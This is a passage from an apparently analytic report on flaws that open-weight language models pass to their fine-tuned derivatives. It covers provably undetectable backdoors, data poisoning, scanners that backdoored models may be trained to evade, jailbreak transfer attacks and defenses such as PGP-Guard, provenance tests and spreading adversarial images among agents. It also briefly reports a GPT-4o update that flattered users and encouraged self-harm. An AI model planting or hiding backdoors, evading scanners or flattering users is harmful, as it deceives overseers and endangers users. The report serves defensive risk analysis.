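The oldest checkpoint of a base model may be the one its developer saved after pretraining. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-8B-Base could reveal a backdoor added in post-training, but not one from poisoned pretraining data. Post-training also changes a model far more than Khilar's short fine-tunes did, so a trigger might not stand out.

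### What is provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find. This first result applies to people who can run the model but not see its weights. The attacker adds a component to a classifier. The component checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, returns the answer the attacker chose. Finding an input that activates the backdoor without the secret key would require forging a signature.

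A person who downloads an open-weight model can inspect the weights and might notice such a component. The second result covers this case only for simple networks with one layer of random features and a trained output layer. The attacker picks the random features from a secretly altered distribution and then trains honestly. As Khilar summarizes, the proofs assume that one of two problems, continuous learning with errors or sparse principal component analysis, is too hard for any efficient algorithm. Under that assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights.

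The theorem doesn't cover large language models, because training adjusts all their layers. It therefore doesn't prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a model from someone who has its weights. Khilar cites later work that extends similar results beyond the original simple case, to pretrained image models and some deep networks.

All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, which fits a malicious publisher better than an outsider who plants text on the web. But for attackers who can only poison training data, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if training can learn to recognize a trigger from poisoned examples, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the trigger. Backdoors planted by outsiders may therefore be easier to find in principle, although no current tool finds them reliably.

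### How much a clean scan should reassure

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on how often the scanner misses one. If p is the probability before the scan, m is the miss rate and there are no false alarms, the probability afterward is

p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

Suppose 1 percent of the models on a site have a backdoor. If a scanner misses 12 percent of backdoors, as in Microsoft's fixed-response test, a clean scan lowers the probability that a model has one from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent. If half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, the overall miss rate is 56 percent and the probability falls only to about 0.6 percent. If an attacker has trained the model to evade that scanner, the miss rate could be close to 100 percent, and a clean scan would barely lower the probability.

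The miss rate for inherited backdoors is unknown, so nobody can yet do this calculation for a real derivative. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes its own scanner, which combines weight comparison, trigger search and activation probes. The paper presents the results as support for deciding which models to investigate further, not for approving a model as clean.

A positive result is more informative, because anyone can check a suspected trigger by trying it. But false alarms could burden a site that scans every upload. Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 20 percent, or 2,000 false alarms per 10,000 clean models.

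## Can a flaw in the base be repaired in all its derivatives?

Nobody can currently repair a flaw in all the derivatives of an open-weight model. The base's developer can publish a corrected version, but each derivative has its own copy of the old weights, so its maker has to learn of the flaw and rebuild the model. Makers can also add defenses to their own derivatives. In tests by Tan and colleagues, existing defenses mostly gave modest protection against jailbreaks developed on the base model. A new defense did much better, but it isn't clear why it works.

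### Hosted models and downloaded copies

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

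A company that builds on an open base and hosts the resulting model can fix a flaw for all its users at once. Cursor, for example, could do this for a flaw that Composer 2 inherited from Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot couldn't fix Composer 2 for Cursor's users. Repairing a whole lineage therefore takes a separate decision by everyone who runs one of its models.

Deleting a flawed model from a site doesn't end its use, and it can create a new risk. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scenario in which a model's author disappears from Hugging Face and an attacker uploads a malicious model under the same name. Software that still fetches the model by name could download the attacker's version.

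### Reporting the flaw

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each reported software security flaw an identifier, so that everyone affected knows which flaw a warning is about. The program mostly does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behavior, which it asks people to report through separate channels (OpenAI, 2025). A jailbreak for gpt-oss-120b would therefore get no identifier from OpenAI, even though other people run copies of the model.

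NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models, with one exception for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored. According to the post, the identifiers exist to track separate, fixable flaws, and most attacks on models exploit either normal model behavior or a badly protected application. The CVE program's AI working group, which is drafting guidance on the question, told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications rather than models.

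The exception makes sense for inherited flaws. A backdoor is a single reproducible flaw in identifiable files, and anyone who knows the trigger can test a derivative in minutes. Separate identifiers for jailbreaks would be much less useful, since an automated attack can find dozens of working prompts for one model. But NVIDIA goes too far in treating susceptibility to such attacks as a property of models in general. Some jailbreaks found on a base work much better on its fine-tunes than on other models, so the makers of those fine-tunes could learn something specific from a warning about the base.

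In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. It would include standardized reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone whose system might be affected. For inherited flaws, the shared infrastructure is the most important part, because the person who finds a flaw in one model seldom knows who runs related models.

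Disclosure is also harder to time for open weights. OpenAI asks people who report a flaw to keep the details confidential until it has a fix or adequate mitigation in place. A fix to a hosted model can reach every user on the same day, but publishing corrected weights for a base model reveals that the old ones had a flaw. Comparing the two versions may then help attackers find it while most derivatives are still vulnerable.

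### Correcting the base and rebuilding its derivatives

Correcting the base doesn't repair its existing derivatives. In the two-weight model from the first section, the base has weights (1, 1.5), where the 1.5 is the flaw, and a derivative has (1.2, 1.5). If the developer corrects the base to (1, 0), the derivative keeps the flaw. Its maker can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base or add the correction, (0, −1.5), to the derivative's weights. Both methods give (1.2, 0) here. In a real network their results would differ, because the effect of each weight depends on the others, so the maker would have to test the repaired model.

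The work needed to repair a derivative depends on how it was made. The maker of a quantized copy only has to quantize the corrected base. The maker of a LoRA derivative can load the existing adapter on top of the corrected weights W′, which gives W′ + BA instead of W + BA. The adapter may work less well than before, because training fitted B and A to the old weights. A full fine-tune needs its original data and a new training run. That run takes about six GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter models in Tan and colleagues' study, but would take far more for a heavily trained model like Composer 2.

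Some LoRA derivatives might receive a correction automatically. The loading code for namanadep's adapter fetches its base from Qwen by name, so if Qwen replaced the files under that name, new downloads would use the corrected weights. However, the attacker in Unit 42's scenario exploits the same automatic download.

The correction also has to remove the flaw rather than hide it. The defensive training that Yang and colleagues studied made a weakness harder to find but didn't remove it. A developer who had tested only with the ordinary GCG attack could have sent everyone a correction that didn't work.

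### Finding the descendants

Makers don't always say which base they used, as with Composer 2. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that identifies a model's parent from its answers alone. It sends the same prompts to two models and calculates

μ = (prompts on which both models give the same next token) / (all prompts)

The prompts are short random sequences with no obvious continuation. A prompt such as "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model continues it with "be".

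Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the test compares the suspect model with several possible parents and with control models that aren't its ancestors. It identifies the most similar candidate as the parent only if that candidate's agreement with the suspect is significantly higher than every other model's, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with one candidate parent on 60 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the next most similar model on 45 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. If heavy fine-tuning had lowered agreement with the candidate to 46 percent, the gap would be 1 point, too small to identify a parent.

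Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95 percent of the parent–child pairs the test identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all true pairs. At that rate, it would miss roughly 300 to 600 of the 2,984 fine-tunes listed directly under Qwen2.5-7B. It might miss more, because that base is larger than any in the study and the team didn't test the method on models whose developers had tried to disguise their origin. False matches would also be a bigger problem in a search of all of Hugging Face, because most models there don't descend from the flawed base.

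To repeat the test for the same flawed base, an investigator can reuse the answers from the base and the controls and query only each new suspect. However, the test identifies only one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* describes a method that returns a set of models, designed to include every true ancestor with a chosen probability. Its evaluation covered 455 Hugging Face models. Such a set would help when a backdoor has entered a lineage through an intermediate fine-tune or a merge.

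Attackers can use the same tests to choose which base to develop their jailbreaks on, though they don't always need to, because some companies name their base models publicly, as Tan and colleagues note of Replit and Phind. Keeping the base secret gives limited protection, since strong attacks often work even when developed on the wrong base, and it makes it harder to warn the product's owner.

### Reaching the people who maintain them

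Warning the makers of affected products is difficult even for ordinary software. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Olandt recommended that each product's component list include a standard reference to every component's source. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should handle the report.

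As Olandt advises, model makers could name the exact checkpoint they started from. At present, a warning may have to pass through several people, because about one fine-tune in five is built on another fine-tune. If one maker in the chain has lost interest, those further down may never hear about the flaw.

Some makers of derivatives wouldn't want every repair. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The makers of those models have no reason to fix a jailbreak, though they would presumably want to know about a backdoor that steals their passwords.

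### What the maker of a derivative can do alone

Tan and colleagues tested seven defenses against PGP, an attack they designed to transfer from a base model to its fine-tunes. The table shows the transfer success rate in percent, averaged over five fine-tunes of each base.

| Defense | What it does | Llama 2 7B | Average over eight bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.6 | 75.9 |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts that look unlike natural text | 69.6 | 75.9 |
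| In-context defense | Adds examples of refusals to each prompt | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Self-reminder | Adds an instruction to behave safely | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Intent-aware training | Adds 1,000 examples labeled with the user's intent | 58.8 | 59.7 |
| Circuit breakers | Trains an adapter to disrupt harmful internal states | 54.6 | 58.6 |
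| PGP-Guard | Secretly transforms the base before fine-tuning | 18.2 | 26.1 |

The perplexity filter had no effect because PGP's prompts read like ordinary language. The other existing defenses helped more on some bases than others. Circuit breakers on Qwen2.5 produced the largest drop in the attack's success rate, from 86.2 to 58.8 percent.

PGP-Guard, the team's own defense, is by far the most effective in the table. Before fine-tuning, the derivative's maker uses a random secret key to rearrange the base's weights in a way that should leave its outputs unchanged. The attacker has only the public base to develop jailbreaks on.

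PGP-Guard had little effect on ordinary performance. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 29.3 percent with the defense and 28.3 percent without it. On one programming task, the share of answers with valid syntax fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent.

The team also simulated an attacker who guesses keys at random and fine-tunes a test model with each guess. The best of ten guesses succeeded 29.9 percent of the time on average across three bases, compared with 25.3 percent for the usual attack on the same defended models. Each guess took about 12 GPU hours, so the attacker gained little for the compute.

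PGP-Guard works only if the derivative's weights stay private, because an attacker who has them could reconstruct an approximate key, as the team acknowledges. It therefore can't protect the thousands of fine-tunes that people publish on Hugging Face. It also wouldn't remove a backdoor by itself, because a transformation that preserves the base's outputs also preserves its response to a trigger.

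### Why might the secret transformation work?

Tan and colleagues attribute the protection to the transformed base having a different "representational basis" from the public one. Their equations don't support this explanation for the internal states that PGP uses. The transformation rearranges weights inside each block of the network without changing the block's output, so the states passed from layer to layer also stay the same. Before fine-tuning, every jailbreak should work exactly as well on the transformed base as on the public one. Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning changing the two bases differently.

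One of the transformation's two parts reorders the units in each feed-forward block, together with the weights leading into and out of them. This shouldn't affect fine-tuning, because each unit still gets the same gradient. Apart from rounding and other random differences, training on the same data would produce the same model with its units in a different order.

The other part multiplies some attention weights by random factors and divides the matching weights by the same factors. This can affect fine-tuning. Suppose the model uses only the product q·k of two weights, and the loss falls as the product falls, with a slope of 1. The gradient for each weight is then the value of the other. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step gives

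original: q = 1, k = 1 → q = 0.99, k = 0.99, product 0.98

scaled: q = 4, k = 0.25 → q = 3.9975, k = 0.21, product 0.84

Both versions start with a product of 1, but the same training step changes the scaled version about eight times as much. The optimizers developers normally use would give different numbers, but their results also depend on the scale of the weights.

Scaling could therefore make the derivative drift further from the public base, which would break jailbreaks that had only a small margin. But two results count against this explanation. PGP's success hardly changed when the team varied the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning, and the defended models performed about as well as undefended ones on ordinary tasks.

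Another possibility is that the transformation changed the base's outputs. These models encode the position of each token by rotating pairs of numbers in the attention calculation, a step the published equations leave out. With this rotation, the scaling factors cancel only if both numbers in a pair have the same factor. If the team's code didn't ensure this, the transformation would have changed the base's outputs before fine-tuning began.

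A simple check would be to run the jailbreaks on the transformed base before any fine-tuning, where they should succeed as often as on the public one. The next step would be to fine-tune one copy with only the reordering and another with only the scaling, since the study doesn't test the two separately. Until someone does, the drop from 75.9 to 26.1 percent is promising but lacks a convincing explanation, and an attacker who understood the cause might find a way around it.

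### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they only have to document their own changes and new training data.

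Few derivatives come close to this threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third would be about 487,000 GPU hours, while Tan and colleagues' fine-tunes of models this size took about six.

Responsibility for an inherited flaw is usually split. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the original provider keeps the duties for the model, while a company that builds it into a product is responsible for the resulting AI system. If the original provider trains the model further, the result still counts as the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The developer would therefore remain responsible for a corrected base, but the duties that the European Commission lists don't include repairing other people's derivatives.

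The Act requires providers to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation, which could include warnings. But free and open-source models are exempt if their developers publish the weights and don't charge for them, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but to the authorities rather than to the makers of derivatives. Many derivatives are based on smaller open models, whose providers may have no legal duty to pass on a warning.

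The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026, but models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two of the most common bases. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and they cover only the AI Act. Other laws would determine whether someone harmed by an inherited flaw could claim damages, and from whom.

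### Repairs by outsiders

Open weights also make some repairs easier, because outsiders can study and fix a model without its developer's permission. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Many methods for detecting backdoors need access to the weights, and researchers outside the companies that made the models developed GlitchPatch, the repair for glitch tokens. A company that runs an open model can fix its own copy as soon as it knows how, whereas one that relies on someone else's hosted model has to wait for the owner, who may not consider the flaw worth fixing.

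Attackers benefit from the same access to the weights, which GCG needs. Outsiders who repair a base also have even more trouble spreading the fix than its developer would, because they have to persuade strangers to switch to modified weights, just as someone planting a backdoor would. A published method such as GlitchPatch avoids this problem because each maker can apply and test it without having to trust a new set of weights.

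## How much does common ancestry raise the chance that many models fail together?

Common ancestry can raise the chance that many models fail together from almost zero to a substantial level. Suppose that 100 systems each have a 30 percent chance of failing under some attack. If they fail independently, the chance that at least 60 fail together is about one in two billion. If they all descend from one base model, and each has a 75 percent chance of inheriting a flaw in it, that chance is about 40 percent.

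These figures come from a simple model of inheritance. It overstates the benefit of separate ancestry, because unrelated models also share many weaknesses. It also overstates how often inherited flaws cause harm, because an attack has to reach each system and get past its other safeguards.

### A model of common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems at once because of one flaw they share. Let q be the probability that a base model has a certain flaw, and let r be the retention rate, the chance that a derivative keeps it. For now, assume that derivatives get the flaw only from the base and that each one keeps or loses it independently of the others. Then

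P(one derivative has the flaw) = qr

P(two derivatives both have it) = qr²

The correlation between two derivatives is 1 if they always fail together and 0 if the failure of one gives no information about the other. It equals

(qr² − q²r²) / (qr(1 − qr)) = r(1 − q) / (1 − qr)

Suppose the base model has a flaw with probability q = 0.4, and each derivative of a flawed base independently fails with probability r = 0.75. Each derivative then has an overall failure probability of 0.3, and the correlation between two derivatives' failures is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. Derivatives fail only if the base has the flaw, so once one has failed, the chance that a second fails rises from 30 to 75 percent.

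The table applies these values to 100 systems.

| Ancestry | Average number failing | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that at least 60 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate bases | 30 | 4.6 | Nearly 100% | About 1 in 2 billion |
| Ten lineages of 10 | 30 | 11.9 | 99.4% | 0.9% |
| Two lineages of 50 | 30 | 26.1 | 64% | 16% |
| One lineage of 100 | 30 | 36.8 | 40% | 40% |

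The average number of failures is the same in every row, but common ancestry changes the spread. Testing systems one at a time would not reveal this difference. With one lineage, there is a 60 percent chance that the base is sound and nothing fails. If the base is flawed, about 75 systems fail, and almost never fewer than 60. With ten lineages, 60 or more failures are almost impossible unless at least seven of the ten bases are flawed.

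The result also depends heavily on the retention rate. Here q stays at 0.4.

| Retention rate | Average number failing | Correlation within a lineage | At least 60 fail, one lineage | At least 60 fail, ten lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.38 | 1.1% | 0.0005% |
| 0.6 | 24 | 0.47 | 22% | 0.03% |
| 0.75 | 30 | 0.64 | 40% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 36 | 0.84 | 40% | 5% |

If all the systems descend from one base model, the chance that enough of them fail together rises sharply when the retention rate r passes 0.6, the share of systems that has to fail. The retention rates measured for jailbreaks are below 0.6 for GCG and above it for PGP.

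The same average retention rate can produce very different risks of many derivatives failing together. If every flaw has a 50 percent chance of surviving in each derivative independently, the chance of at least 60 failures is 1.1 percent. If half of all flaws survive in every derivative and the other half in none, the average is still 50 percent, but the chance of at least 60 failures is 20 percent. The GCG results fit either pattern.

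### Flaws that cross lineages

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all the bases have the flaw, perhaps because their developers trained on the same poisoned web pages. Otherwise, each base has it independently with probability one third, so the overall q is still 0.4. With ten lineages, the chance that at least 60 systems fail rises from 0.9 percent to about 10 percent. Splitting the systems into more lineages can't bring that chance much below 10 percent, because the common flaw affects all of them.

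In this example, the correlation between two systems from different lineages is only 0.11. A low correlation between unrelated models therefore does not rule out a large joint failure.

### Unrelated models make many of the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared error concern ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake on two public leaderboards (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

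More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they instead do so on 91 percent, halfway from 82 to 100, the simplest version of κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

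One study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. This was meant to exclude similarity due to distillation or continued training. Similarity still rose with capability, but the study doesn't establish why. If the trend has continued, today's leading models have more mistakes in common than those it tested.

Different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on the same questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

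Some of this agreement arises because certain questions are hard for every model, whether or not the models share a cause of failure. Suppose half of a set of attacks succeed 60 percent of the time on any model and the other half never succeed. Two models that fail independently on each attack will both fail on 18 percent of the set, while their average failure rate of 30 percent would suggest 9 percent. The correlation between their failures is 0.43, even though the models are unrelated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst changes the baseline for independence or the set of models and questions.

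An attacker has little reason to care whether an attack works on every model because the models are related or because the attack is strong. Correcting for difficulty helps explain why models fail together, but it doesn't make joint failures less likely.

### Are related models more alike?

In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Models with the same architecture or from the same company do not necessarily share weights.

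One pair that does share weights agreed far more. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model, which builds on a Llama text model, and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed even more often, on 99.87 percent of such questions, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

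Comparisons of model families give mixed results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.67 between vision-language models in the same family and 0.53 between those in different families. The errors of its 17 models were about as varied as those of three independent models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when 15 models estimated quantities. The typical correlation in that study was about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

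### Separating shared weights from shared data

To isolate the effect of shared weights, researchers need several models trained separately on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used models with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 different datasets, with three separate pretraining runs for each dataset. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models and recorded how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

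The table compares pairs of finished models. A jailbreak is "reliable" if it works at least nine times in ten on the first model. Attack templates are reusable texts that can carry different harmful requests. The last column shows how often a template that was 10 to 20 points more successful than another on the first model was less successful than the other on the second.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks also reliable on the second model | Template rankings reversed |
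|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Shared weights affect which jailbreaks work much more than shared data does. Sharing data as well as the rest of the training method adds only 0.032 to the correlation, while sharing the weights adds another 0.173. The pattern held for all 25 datasets, and models with 150 and 300 million parameters showed a similar gap.

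The team also repeated one pretraining run twice on its own hardware, with the same initial weights and data order. Tiny differences in how GPUs carry out calculations still led to different models. After safety training, models from different repeats had a correlation of 0.844, much closer to the correlation for separate runs than to that for models with the same pretrained weights. Even if two developers follow the same recipe exactly, they have to start from the same trained weights to get nearly the same vulnerabilities.

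Part of the high correlation between unrelated models comes from general difficulty, which hides much of the effect of ancestry. Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each template and the general difficulty of each request on the prompts where they could. On those prompts, the correlation gap between models that share weights and models that share only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

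The middle column of the table is more worrying for the risk of joint failure, because most of the overlap was there without common ancestry. A reliable jailbreak had a 59 percent chance of being reliable on a model with different weights and data, compared with 75 percent on one with the same pretrained weights. The 75 percent is also partly an effect of the cutoff for reliability, because a prompt that works 91 percent of the time on one model may work 89 percent of the time on a nearly identical one and miss the cutoff.

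Real derivatives would probably overlap less than these near-twins, which differed only in the order of their safety training. Models from rival companies would probably also overlap less than the unrelated pairs here, which all had the same architecture and safety data. The experiment separates the effect of shared weights from that of shared data, but it doesn't show how big the gap is for large commercial models or for fine-tunes trained on different tasks.

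### Distillation can make unrelated models fail alike

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure joint vulnerability more directly. They ask how many different inputs an attacker needs to break a chosen share of a group of models. For M models, their measure is

SAR = (smallest number of inputs that together break the chosen share) / M

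SAR is 1/8 if one input breaks all eight models in a group, and 1 if each model needs its own input. The exact value is very hard to compute, so it is estimated by repeatedly searching for an input that breaks as many of the remaining models as possible, then setting those models aside.

One study measured how many inputs it took to break every model in a group. For eight language models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained each model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of six models, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Training models from different lineages on the same model's outputs can apparently give them more weaknesses in common.

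Some of the drop may also come from fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals, because the study counts a model that answers a plain harmful request as already broken. In a group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent during the training, while SAR for breaking 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent. A control group trained on unrelated text would show how much of the change is due to general weakening. The team's experiment with image classifiers is less affected by this problem. Training 20 of them on labels from one teacher sharply reduced the number of inputs needed to fool them, with little change in how easy each classifier was to fool.

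### The argument against software monoculture

Concern about shared flaws predates language models. By one estimate, Microsoft Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that this made the whole of society easier to attack. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Backup machines protect against random breakdowns, they wrote, but only a mix of different systems protects against an attack that can reach every machine with the same flaw. The report's publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, but the argument doesn't depend on the publisher's motives.

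*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the same danger with AI agents. The researchers simulated up to a million agents that all ran one vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, with different assigned personalities. The agents chatted in random pairs and could pass on images from their memory. After the researchers put one adversarial image into a single agent's memory, nearly all the agents were behaving harmfully within 27 to 31 rounds.

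The image spread like an infection. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance of passing it on in a chat and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in each round. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The image dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, it spreads exponentially at first, and Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

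In a mixed population, where the image works on only a share s of the agents, the first term of the same equation becomes βc(s − c)/2. The image then dies out if s is at most 2γ/β, which is 25 percent when β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. For derivatives of one base, s would be roughly the lineage's share of all agents multiplied by the retention rate. This calculation assumes that agents contact each other at random. A group of agents that mostly talk to each other could still have an outbreak even if their lineage is rare overall.

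### When a monoculture is safer

Birman and Schneider's *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) replies that the usual argument "oversimplifies and misleads". Their view grew out of a workshop on a US Air Force plan to install nearly identical software on all new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack.

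Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture helps against these attacks, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and use it everywhere. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes these attacks worse. Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that others place in it. Diversity can be harmful here, because it gives the attacker more kinds of machine to try.

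In the table of 100 systems, the chance that at least one system fails is 40 percent with one lineage and 99.4 percent with ten. This difference matters for trust attacks. If the systems are agents that act on each other's messages without checking them, one failure may be enough to compromise the others, and ten lineages would then be more dangerous than one. Ten lineages are much safer against a mass failure if each system works alone.

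Attacks on inherited flaws correspond to technology attacks. To defend against these, Birman and Schneider recommend keeping the common software but adding automated diversity, such as randomly rearranging a program's memory each time it starts. An attack that depends on the exact layout then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. The closest equivalent for language models is PGP-Guard, which secretly transforms a base's weights. Such a defense would lower r in the model of 100 systems, though it isn't yet clear why PGP-Guard works.

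Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, later accepted some of the criticism. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) argues that one system run by experts is more secure than two run by people with less skill, and that two systems add little diversity over one. That seems too pessimistic for large joint failures, since a second lineage cuts the chance of 60 failures from 40 to 16 percent in the example. But if 30 failures are already a disaster, a second lineage raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 64 percent, because either base can cause one. Whether a second lineage helps therefore depends on how many failures society can tolerate.

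### A different problem in shared decisions

Algorithms can also do harm by being alike, even if none of them is flawed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that hire one candidate each. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than its own ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often have had a different favorite who was still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

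This loss occurs without an attack or a sudden change in conditions, so it is separate from common-cause failure. It may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm can combine many independent estimates. In its simulations, this kind of monoculture did slightly better than a market in which every firm used a different algorithm. Combining estimates would help less if the underlying models tended to make the same mistakes.

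Kim and colleagues tested hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms used one model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3 percent would get none. When 20 firms used various language models, about 20 percent got none.

### Many derivatives or one closed model?

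If 100 companies use the same closed model through its owner's servers, they all run the same weights, so r is 1 for a flaw in those weights. With q = 0.4, there is a 40 percent chance that all 100 systems have the flaw, compared with a 40 percent chance that about 75 do if the companies run derivatives of one open base. By this measure, the closed model is slightly worse.

The comparison changes when we include repair time. Suppose the owner fixes the closed model in one day, while the makers of the derivatives take 60 days on average. The flaw then lasts for 100 system-days with the closed model and 4,500 with the derivatives. The owner can also see attacks on all of its customers and may notice a pattern after the first few. Attackers can't download the closed model's weights, which makes attacks such as GCG harder to develop.

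On the other hand, a bad decision by the owner of a hosted model affects everyone who uses it. When OpenAI released the overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, the model's users had no separate copy to fall back on. By contrast, a bad new release of an open base does not change existing derivatives. Schneider describes a similar tradeoff for servers. Putting them in one place makes them easier to monitor, but the software that manages them becomes a very valuable target.

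A closed model is safer than separately run derivatives when its owner can find and fix a flaw quickly, but the derivatives are less exposed to an outage or a harmful update at one company. Both options give less protection than several unrelated models would, though even unrelated models share many weaknesses.

### What else has to go wrong

An inherited flaw makes many systems fail together only if each one receives an input that triggers it, has permissions that let the failure do harm, and has no other safeguard that stops it. A chatbot without tools can't send someone's passwords to an attacker, even if it has the same backdoor as an agent that can.

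Suppose the base has the flaw and a derivative keeps it with probability 0.75. The attack reaches half of the systems, 40 percent have dangerous permissions and the safeguards miss half of the attacks. The chance that a given derivative causes harm is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.075

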